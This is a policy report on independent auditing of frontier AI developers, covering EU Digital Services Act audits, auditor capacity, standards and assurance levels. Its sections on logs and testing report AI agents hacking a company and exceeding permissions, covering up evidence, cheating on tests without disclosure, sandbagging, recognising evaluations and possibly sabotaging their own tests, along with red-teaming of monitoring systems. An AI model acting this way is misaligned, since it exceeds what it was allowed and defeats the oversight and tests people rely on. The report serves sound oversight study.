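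### Nearly every platform fails, and most duties pass

The 2025 round is the latest with complete figures. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares it with the first round.

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
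| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Temu and XNXX.com should also have been in the second round but had not published audits by December 2025 (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026, *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*).

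One failed duty is normally enough to make an overall opinion negative, so the overall opinions look severe and are nearly useless for comparing platforms. The conclusions on individual duties are more informative, and KPMG, which audits some of these platforms, describes a steady improvement in them. Platforms may well be complying better, but the percentages leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, including some of the most contentious.

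Other results also need careful interpretation. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 but the highest share of them in 2025. Its auditor gave one verdict per article of the law, and KPMG then counted that verdict once for every duty in the article, which may exaggerate the change. X received no negative conclusions on individual duties in 2025, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open. Facebook and Instagram's auditor faced the same situation and gave no overall opinion, so the auditors evidently had no common rule for such cases.

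Auditors were willing to fail clients on specific points. Platforms must promptly tell anyone who reports illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. In the second round, 43% of audit reports contained a negative conclusion on this duty, the highest share for any requirement. No report contained a negative conclusion on recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see. These systems may have improved, since there were some negative conclusions on them the year before. But it's also much easier to show that a platform sent a notice late than to show that its algorithm is harmful.

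### The platforms defined the words

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that auditors in the first round mostly avoided interpreting the law. EY's criteria for Facebook repeated the legal text and, where available, added Facebook's own definitions. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. So Facebook decided that 72 hours was "timely" for handling a complaint, and that users broke the law "frequently" only if they did so seven times in a year. Holznagel found no case in which EY told Facebook that its interpretation was inadequate. Illinois auditors could be in a similar position, because they will mostly check developers against frameworks that the developers wrote.

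Auditors disagreed even about simpler duties. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how the auditors of eight platforms handled a rule on disclosing influencer marketing. All eight platforms passed, although the auditors understood the rule differently and some checked much less thoroughly than others.

The auditors were most cautious about algorithms. EY's report on YouTube declined to give an opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and Holznagel found similar statements from KPMG and Deloitte. A firm might add such a disclaimer because it doesn't understand algorithms, but an expert firm might also add one because it is worried about being sued. Lack of access probably wasn't the main obstacle in YouTube's audit. EY was able to inspect the recommender system's code and check that the main parameters matched the public description, but it did not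 go on to judge whether the system was creating the risks that the law is concerned with.

Holznagel argues that the law requires auditors to interpret it, and that disagreements between them would be useful. This is persuasive for a word such as "frequently", where an auditor can propose a number and defend it, but less so for systemic risks. If two auditors disagree about how much harm to civic debate is acceptable, a platform can hire the more lenient one.

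### X replaced a critical auditor

The large firms also withheld conclusions on duties that the Commission was investigating. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised auditors to do this in many cases. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received disclaimers on systemic risk. The auditors explained that the Commission might have important evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects they feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them. Holznagel found no legal basis for the practice, and by December 2025 the Commission had not formally addressed it.

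FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, reached conclusions anyway. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but did not give it to the auditor. FTI also explained some of its criteria, such as the readability tests it used to judge whether X's terms and conditions were in plain language.

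X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then hired BDO, which followed the industry guidance and withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation.

FTI worked under the same law and the same vague criteria as the other auditors, and it did so during an open investigation. Its report shows that an auditor could reach conclusions in those conditions, but not that FTI's conclusions were right or that the other firms were less able. X may also have been easier to criticise, as Holznagel acknowledges. X replaced FTI after it had done the work, and a test of competence at entry would not have prevented that.

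### The third round and ChatGPT

Platforms began publishing their third round of audits in late 2026. Some reports were still missing on 1 December, so there is no tally to compare with the first two rounds. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, but they give auditors more specific criteria than the law's requirement for "appropriate and proportionate" measures.

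FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to introduce age verification across its site, and FTI rejected its argument that doing so would threaten adults' privacy and send users to less safe alternatives. Unlike X, Pornhub had kept the auditor that had criticized it, but a year of bad publicity had not changed its policy. If the Commission agrees with FTI, it will have to enforce the rule itself.

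These audits will soon cover a frontier developer, OpenAI. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). ChatGPT will then need an independent audit at least once a year, according to Search Engine Journal. The audit will concern OpenAI's duties under the Digital Services Act, so it won't replace the Illinois audit of catastrophic risk. But some of the evidence could overlap, and OpenAI may find it convenient to hire the same firm for both. If OpenAI makes the same choice as most of the platforms, that firm will be one of the Big Four.

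## Who could audit frontier AI developers today, and how many people would it take?

The Big Four accounting firms know how to run a large audit, but most of the people who understand frontier models well work for the developers or a few small non-profits. Basic audits of the developers that Illinois is likely to cover would need at most about ten full-time people. Audits as deep as the outside work now under way at Anthropic could need about 80, nearly all specialists in testing models. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the right skills for a strong auditing regime, and that training more may take longer than many expect. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whose courses teach some of those skills, also describes the AI field as very small.

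### Specialist evaluators know the models

The most prominent specialist is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that relies on donations. According to METR's list of its work, in 2026 it tested two models before release, reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, and attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

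The depth of this work varies a lot. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from a single internal document for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

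METR mainly assesses how dangerous a model or practice is. An Illinois auditor will instead have to sign a conclusion on whether a company followed its own framework. METR could learn to do this, but its published reviews don't show that it already can.

An auditor would also need very good security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. The Pentagon inspects assessors' own systems before they begin work, but Illinois does not.

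Other specialists have skills that METR may not. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* describes five kinds of audit, including tests of a system's behaviour and checks on its training data and computing power. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, reported in August that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effect was small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to work for AI companies. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, as saying that newer models' written reasoning no longer reveals that they have recognised someone. An auditor who didn't know this could be misled by a reassuring result from a standard test.

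METR helped to launch the AI Evaluator Forum, which has twelve member organisations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of them share funders and staff. For example, one of METR's board members was a founding adviser to Transluce. Much of the money comes from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for these ties. If a state disqualified auditors because of them, it could lose several candidates.

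Strict rules on personal ties would shrink the pool of auditors further. METR shares a research centre with some staff of AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic under accountants' independence rules, and that it has too few staff for the job anyway. The two problems are connected, because in a field this small most experts know people at the companies they would audit.

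### Accounting and security firms know how to audit

The Big Four have the opposite problem. EY, Deloitte and KPMG declined to judge platforms' algorithms in some of their European audits. But the Big Four can afford to hire model specialists or subcontract to an evaluator, which the Illinois test of competence allows.

Anthropic has divided the work between different kinds of organisation. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio (a non-profit that works on biological risks) and the consultancy Accenture, and says the company is in early talks with others. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting or consortia where no single organisation has enough expertise. For an Illinois audit, though, one lead auditor must still certify the results, including other people's work.

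Cybersecurity assessors could do part of the job well. An Illinois framework must cover the security of unreleased models, which is close to what they already examine. Some of the Pentagon's assessors might welcome the work while their own programme is suspended. Cybersecurity assessors know how to check whether a company really restricts access to a system, but most have probably never tested whether a model will help someone build a weapon.

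Some assessors have already moved into AI. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sells accredited AI assurance. Its chief executive criticised the White House accord in Fortune under the heading "Who audits the AI auditors?" (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The question is fair, but Schellman would gain if the answer favoured accredited firms.

### Academics propose audits more often than they do them

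Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing and kept the 58 that examined how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. The aerospace industry has used independent outside auditors for this kind of audit since the 1960s. In AI, nearly two thirds of the documents proposed or outlined an audit approach instead of applying an existing one. Davis and colleagues also found that the roles people played in these audits differed from those traditionally expected of an independent auditor.

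Fewer than a third of the documents covered general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems, and healthcare was the most common application. The search ended in November 2024, so it missed most of METR's deeper work. Even so, the results suggest that universities have many more people who can design an audit than people who have audited a frontier developer. Exceptions include Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies.

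Government institutes have tested frontier models and can handle secrets, but Irwin reports that most people working on American proposals expect government to be too slow and too exposed to politics. States also have smaller budgets than the federal government. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a bill that would have the government do some of the auditing while private auditors build capacity. That would help with a temporary shortage of auditors, but the government would recruit from the same small group of specialists.

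### How many people Illinois would need

The number of auditors needed depends on how many developers the act covers and how much work each audit takes. In February 2025 METR listed eight companies with published frontier safety policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Some of them may fall below the Illinois thresholds for computing power or revenue, and companies not on the list, such as Nvidia, may exceed both. Five to twelve covered developers seems a reasonable estimate.

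A light audit would mostly check records. It might take a lead auditor, a records specialist, a security engineer and a model-safety specialist two months, or eight person-months in total. They could interview staff and compare the framework with a sample of releases, but would have little time to test safeguards themselves. Two people, one from METR and one from the research organisation Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking only OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. Giving each of the ten topics in an Illinois framework the same attention would add about 14 person-months.

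Suppose a deep audit adds six specialists, working inside the developer all year, to the light audit's team. This matches the six METR staff who, according to Irwin, are getting employee-like access at Anthropic. If each specialist works ten months a year after holidays and training, the six add 60 person-months, bringing the total for a deep audit to 68.

Massachusetts's proposed Mass Wins Act, which legislators were still negotiating in mid-November, would require annual compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. The middle row of the table adds three such evaluations to the light audit, based on the assumption that each takes four specialists two months.

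| Kind of audit | Person-months per developer | Full-time people for 5 developers | Full-time people for 12 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Light, plus three risk evaluations | 32 | 16 | 38 |
| Deep | 68 | 34 | 82 |

The light figures assume that auditors can move from one developer to the next throughout the year. If all twelve developers wanted their audits in the same two months, they would need 48 people at once, including 12 model-safety specialists. This could easily happen in Illinois, because the audit duty starts on the same day for every company that already qualifies. Staggering the audits would reduce the number of people needed at once without having to train more auditors.

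Illinois could probably find enough people for light audits. Deep audits of twelve developers would take 72 full-time specialists, or twelve teams the size of METR's at Anthropic. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs audit standards, told Irwin that ongoing auditing is "a really intensive ask" but not an insurmountable one.

Even the deep audit would fall well short of what Brundage and colleagues eventually want. They define four assurance levels. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues don't think the third or fourth level is feasible yet, so hiring more people would not be enough.

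### Developers can afford auditors more easily than auditors can find staff

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise that matches the development team role for role, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. This requirement may be too strict for a light audit, which can leave some technical work out of scope. It makes sense for a deep audit, but it means auditors must recruit the people developers most want to keep.

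If a specialist costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, a deep audit using the equivalent of 6.8 people would cost about $3.4 million before any spending on computing. That is 0.7% of annual revenue for the smallest company that Illinois covers, and a developer could afford several times that. But auditors have difficulty competing for specialists, because developers can offer them the same money plus shares in the company. Anthropic says that its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, so a researcher who left a developer to audit it would have to give up their shares.

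Donations can pay for some of this. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. At $500,000 a year each, that would pay 70 specialists for two years and leave almost nothing for computing. METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* that it was "investing heavily in hiring", so it seems to want more people than it has. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement from METR that it and other independent organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" and struggle to build tests fast enough or to read all of developers' safety claims.

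### AI tools can read the logs, but people have to check the tools

METR has already used AI for work that people could not have finished in time. In the summer of 2026, it investigated how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left behind about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is about three quarters of a word), and about 1.2 million file fragments from a message board they had set up without permission. If the average transcript was a million tokens long, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 40 working years to read them all. METR used AI agents instead and spent roughly $400,000 on model usage, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026).

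METR's own report called these agents "often unreliable". OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study that measured the problem. GPT-5 caught about 98% of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, but missed some subtle cases. The tools detected 71% to 81% of cases of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, but the researchers had made up all of those cases. The tools also raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, checking all 5,000 takes 833 hours, or about five person-months, which is more than half of the light audit. GPT-5 is well behind the best current models, so newer tools may do better.

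False alarms become a bigger problem when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose the 2,000 catches and 3,000 false alarms came from 100,000 transcripts. If only 20 of those transcripts contained misbehaviour, the same tool would catch nearly all of them but still raise about 3,000 false alarms, roughly 150 for each real case. Illinois audits concern catastrophic risks, so the cases that matter most will probably be very rare.

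An auditor also needs to know what the tool missed, and can estimate this by reading a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. If a sample of 300 contains no misbehaviour, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the unflagged transcripts contain any. But reading 300 transcripts of a million tokens each would take 15,000 hours, or about 94 person-months. That is more than the whole deep audit would take, so this method is practical only for much shorter transcripts.

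It takes less work to plant known examples of misbehaviour in the logs and count how many the tool finds. The resulting detection rate may be too high, because a real agent may hide its misbehaviour better than a researcher can imitate it. A second model could also check the first model's work, preferably one from another developer, since models with similar training may miss the same things.

An auditor may not be free to choose which AI model it uses. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR had to ask OpenAI repeatedly to raise its usage limits, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, so it evidently relied on OpenAI's systems for at least some of the analysis. An auditor in this position is checking a company with the company's own product, and the company can slow the work down. The developer could still have good security reasons for keeping such sensitive logs on its own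 systems. An audit contract could guarantee the computing power in advance and let the auditor also use another developer's model.

None of these checks helps if the logs are incomplete. METR warned in October that AI agents are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said developers should protect their monitoring tools as critical to security. Before trusting an AI to read the logs, an auditor therefore has to establish that the agents could not have edited them.

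The tools are also less useful for the rest of the audit. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents alone would be no more useful to them than none. Someone still has to interview the engineer who skipped a test, decide whether the lapse was material and sign the conclusion. Good tools might save one or two of the eight months in a light audit, but in a deep one the specialists would probably spend much of the saved time checking the tools.

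## What standards would an AI auditor apply?

Auditors need three kinds of rules. In a company audit, accounting rules determine how the company should value its inventory, auditing standards require the auditor to inspect it in person, and quality rules require the audit firm to train and supervise its auditors. AI has documents of each kind, but they don't yet fit together nearly as well.

| Kind of standard | Equivalent in a company audit | Main documents for AI |
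|---|---|---|
| Criteria for the company | Accounting rules | ISO/IEC 42001; the NIST AI Risk Management Framework; developers' own safety frameworks |
| Rules for performing the audit | Auditing standards | ISAE 3000; the AICPA attestation standards |
| Requirements for the auditing organisation | Quality rules for audit firms | ISO/IEC 17021-1; ISO/IEC 42006 |

The criteria are the weakest part of an AI auditor's standards. Brundage and colleagues found no set of criteria for auditing frontier AI that is both universally accepted and detailed enough to use. The rules for performing an audit are much better developed, because accountants wrote them to work for almost any subject.

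### Most criteria leave the hard decisions to the company

To meet ISO/IEC 42001, a company must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its systems, and audit itself regularly. An annex lists 38 controls. The company may leave out any it can justify as unnecessary, and it decides how much risk is acceptable. Schellman certified Anthropic against this standard in January 2025. The certificate was decent evidence that Anthropic managed AI in an organised way, but no evidence of whether a particular model was safe to release.

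The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, covers similar topics under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It is voluntary and has no pass mark. An auditor would first have to turn its broad aims into specific requirements that an organization could fail to meet.

Developers' own safety frameworks come closest to addressing the catastrophic risks that Illinois legislators had in mind. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, most set thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, describe how the company protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and commit the company to halting deployment or development if its safeguards aren't ready in time.

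These commitments are often too vague to audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks on how well they managed risk, and every developer got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most developers scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. Some revised their frameworks without publishing a log of the changes and the reasons for them, so outsiders couldn't easily tell a sensible update from a weakened promise.

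### A developer can comply fully with a weak framework

Clearer wording would help, but a framework can be clear and still be too weak. Suppose a developer promises to withhold any model that scores above 80% on the company's own 100-question test of dangerous biology. A new model scores 74%, and the company releases it. The auditor confirms that staff ran the right test on the right version before the release, and signs a clean conclusion.

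Now suppose that professional virologists average 45% on the same test. The model scores well above that, so the 80% threshold allows the release of models that could give expert-level help with a weapon. The test also has only 100 questions, so the score has a margin of error of about nine percentage points in either direction, and the model's true ability could be above the threshold. If staff gave the model one attempt at each question and no search tools, an outside team that allowed retries and search tools might get 86%.

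The developer has still complied with its framework. An audit of adequacy would examine whether the framework is good enough: whether the test measures the danger, whether the testers brought out the model's full abilities, whether the threshold is low enough, and whether the safeguards would stop a determined user. Answering some of these questions requires new tests. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between outside assessments that confirm a developer's own results and those that use independent methods. An assessor who only confirmed the results would notice if staff had recorded a score of 84% as 74%, but might not discover what the model could do with search tools.

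Auditors would have trouble judging the threshold. They could establish that the model outscores virologists, but their training gives them no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. A legislature or regulator would have to set that limit, or appoint someone to do it. Until then, an auditor could publish the virologists' average, the margin of error and how much effort went into the test, and leave readers to judge the threshold. That would be much more useful than a clean conclusion alone, although the Illinois act doesn't clearly require it.

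Assurance standards give auditors some power to challenge vague frameworks. Under ISAE 3000, the IAASB's standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial information, an auditor must check that the criteria are suitable before accepting the job. An auditor could therefore refuse to start until the developer defined "severe". The rule would do little about the 80% threshold, which is too high but easy to check.

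### What "generally accepted auditing standards" could mean for AI

The "generally accepted auditing standards" that Illinois requires come from American accounting. What is now the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) approved the first short list in 1948 and eventually settled on ten standards. They required auditors to be trained, independent and careful, to plan the work and understand the company's internal controls, to gather enough evidence, and to report in a set way. Much longer and more detailed standards have since replaced them.

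Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. The board took over standards for audits of listed companies and told auditors to cite its standards in their reports instead of the old phrase. Illinois has thus borrowed wording that auditors of listed companies stopped using about 20 years ago.

Auditing standards are "generally accepted" because the profession and the law recognise a body that writes them, and an auditor who ignores them can be held accountable. No such body exists for AI. A very literal reading of the Illinois law would require auditors to apply the rules for financial statements, many of which would make no sense for an AI model. A court seems more likely to accept one of the standards that auditors already use for other subjects.

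The AICPA's attestation standards are the obvious American candidate. They cover examinations, which give reasonable assurance, reviews, which give limited assurance, and agreed-upon procedures, in which the accountant carries out a list of checks and reports the results without drawing a conclusion. Agreed-upon procedures would suit a young field, but they probably wouldn't be enough by themselves in Illinois, because the auditor there must decide whether the developer substantially complied. A bigger drawback of the AICPA standards is that most states let only licensed accounting firms issue reports under them, so METR could copy the methods but could not claim to have worked under the standards.

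ISAE 3000 is more flexible about who does each part of an audit. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains that the standard has separate roles for the company responsible for the subject, whoever measures it, whoever commissions the work and the practitioner who draws the conclusion. A technical specialist can do the measuring, and a regulator can commission the audit. For example, METR could test the model while an accounting firm examined the evidence and signed the report. (BABL AI sells AI audits, so it benefits if clients believe that a suitable framework already exists.) The GAO's government auditing standards are another possibility, as they cover audits of whether a programme works and don't require the auditor to be an accountant.

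None of these documents explains how to test a frontier model. They require enough evidence of the right kind but leave the auditor to decide what qualifies. NIST has begun to fill this gap with an outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, but it put the specific testing methods in an appendix, partly because some are immature. Government AI institutes have also begun to agree on good practice. In July, their ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) set out recommendations for third-party evaluators in *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*.

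### Sustainability auditors don't have to be accountants

The IAASB has written rules for another field in which accountants lacked some of the expertise. Companies publish sustainability reports on matters such as their carbon emissions and treatment of workers, and engineers and environmental consultants were already checking many of these reports. The board therefore opened ISSA 5000, its 2024 standard for this work, to people outside accounting. They must follow ethics and quality rules that an appropriate authority has judged at least as demanding as those for accountants.

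A similar standard for AI would let METR and Deloitte sign conclusions under the same rules. Model testers, who are very scarce, would not have to spend time qualifying as accountants. But someone would have to decide which ethics and quality rules were demanding enough, and no authority has that job for AI.

An AI standard begun today, however, would probably be ready near the end of 2028, after the first Illinois audits had started, since the IAASB needed about two years to get from agreeing on the ISSA 5000 project to approving the text. ISSA 5000 is also new, and applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. Sustainability auditors had an advantage too, because companies had been measuring emissions by common methods for two decades. An auditing standard for AI would not supply the criteria that AI auditors still lack.

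### Requirements for the auditors themselves

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to any organisation that certifies management systems. It covers impartiality, competence and the handling of complaints, and it prevents a certifier from designing a management system and then certifying it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for organisations that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, including knowledge of AI. Together they give a regulator a ready-made way to check a certification body, but neither covers testing models for dangerous capabilities.

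Evaluators have written a standard that is closer to their own work. The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on 4 December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, AEF-1 is a standard and checklist, and Transluce founded and chairs the forum. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 bars payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also protects their freedom to choose methods, measurements and criteria for success. In the biology example, an evaluator working on these terms could give the model search tools even if the developer preferred its own version of the test.

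AEF-1 sets some of the standards for how an evaluator works with a developer and for what makes the evaluator independent. It doesn't set a pass mark for the developer, and an evaluator could meet its conditions and still test badly.

Its independence rules have critics too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the rules miss recent employment at a developer and pending job offers. He imagines an evaluator whose sister works at the company he is evaluating and offers him a job at four times his salary before he has finished. Bak-Coleman also worries that a company won't invite back an evaluator who writes a harsh report, a pressure that disclosure does little to remove.

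The AI Evaluator Forum has since proposed stricter standards for evaluators who work inside developers. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, opposes embedding any organisation that a frontier developer owns or governs, or that does other significant business with one. It also calls on developers to bring in several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. These conditions could exclude a large accounting firm that sells consulting to the developer it would evaluate.

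### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how strong a conclusion an audit can support. At each higher level, the auditor gets more access and takes less on trust.

| Level | Length and access | What readers must still assume | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions, with some internal documents | The company's statements are broadly true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
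| AAL-2: moderate | Months or more; some model internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3: high | Several years; all models, staff and processes, with continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
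| AAL-4: very high | Continuous; also hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that staff followed the release procedure. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but a company determined to hide a model could probably still do so.

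The higher levels also cover more of the company, because an accurate audit of one product can miss risks elsewhere in the company. Auditing a well-protected public chatbot reveals little about an internal research model with fewer safeguards. A company might also secure its public service carefully but leave the servers that store its model weights exposed. A thief who copied the weights could then run the model without any of the protections the auditor had assessed.

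Brundage and colleagues say that today AAL-3 is at least very difficult and AAL-4 is infeasible, mainly because the tools don't exist at the necessary scale. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor has to account for nearly all the company's computing power, using records that the company could not have forged. AAL-4 adds checks that nobody has tampered with the chips. One promising technique lets an outside party test a model inside a sealed computing environment, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have tried it, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

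The institutions are also missing. AAL-3 calls for several accredited auditors, an oversight body that can read unredacted reports, and payment from someone other than the developer. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but they stressed how uncertain this was. METR's embedded staff at Anthropic have some of the access AAL-3 requires, but the company can still redact what METR publishes.

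Accountants' two levels, limited and reasonable assurance, describe how sure the auditor is about a particular question, while an AAL also reflects how much of the company the auditor examined. An auditor who checked every release record could give reasonable assurance that the required tests took place without seeing a model's weights. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields wouldn't count AAL-1 work as an audit.

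If a specialist costs $500,000 a year and works ten months of it, a light audit of eight person-months costs about $400,000, which is within the range for AAL-1. An Illinois auditor has to examine internal controls across the company, which is closer to AAL-2, so developers that pay for a light audit will probably get a fairly thin check of those controls.

### Models change, and they notice tests

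An auditor's conclusions about a model's behaviour are reliable only if customers use the system the auditor tested. A developer can change the risk without changing the model, by loosening a filter, connecting a new tool or sending some users to a different version. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state which model version, safety settings and type of release each conclusion covers, and want the conclusion to lapse when any of these changes materially. Financial auditors have rough numerical guides for what counts as material, but AI auditors haven't agreed on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new audit.

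The auditor also has to assume that the model behaves in normal use as it did in the test. On 2 December, Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases.

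A good test result is much weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested, even though suspicion doesn't prove that it behaved differently. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour. If the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time in similar situations. If it suspected a test in 960 of the runs and may have behaved better as a result, only 40 runs are left, and they rule out only misbehaviour rates above about 7%. Even those 40 may be unreliable, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

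Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. Every model that the AI Security Institute tested for cheating tried to cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of solving it. The models did not reliably disclose this when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. An auditor who looks only at scores could therefore overestimate a model's abilities, or underestimate them if the model deliberately underperforms.

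Developers increasingly use models to build the tests as well. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI used two of their earlier models to debug the systems evaluating those models. A misaligned model could use such a job to sabotage its own test, so an auditor should find out which people or models wrote the testing code.

Researchers disagree about how far real-world data can replace tests. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Steinhardt of Transluce objected that random samples of real conversations don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both seem right. A sample of last month's conversations is good evidence of what the model did then, but it can't show how the model would respond to the first serious attempt to use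 it for an attack, which may be the attempt that matters when the risk is catastrophic.

### What an auditor can still sign

An auditor can still reach firm conclusions about what people at the company did. They can confirm that staff ran the promised tests on a particular version before its release, that the published scores match the original records, and that customers received the tested version. Interviews and meeting notes can show who had the authority to stop the release and whether anyone overruled them. Most of this evidence holds even if the model detected signs that it was being tested, provided that neither the model nor the staff could alter the records.

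The auditor can also report test results, as long as the conclusion stays close to what the test showed. For example, an auditor can support the claim that two testers spent three weeks trying to get past the safeguards of version 5.1 and failed, but not the claim that version 5.1 cannot help anyone build a weapon.

Auditors could check how developers handle some of the tests' weaknesses. A standard might require developers to measure how often a model suspects it is being tested, publish the figure, and explain how they allowed for it. The auditor could then check that they had. This wouldn't restore confidence in the test, but readers would at least learn that a reassuring score came from a model that suspected it was being tested 96% of the time.

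### Industry wants international standards

California's SB 813 has a state agency set criteria for independent verification organisations. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, opposed the bill in a letter two weeks before it became law. The alliance argued that developers sell across borders, so California should build on international standards and accreditation instead of creating its own system. It noted that the international committee for AI standards had already published more than 20 standards. It also thought that approving auditors this early might lead the state to favour particular methods before anyone knew which were best.

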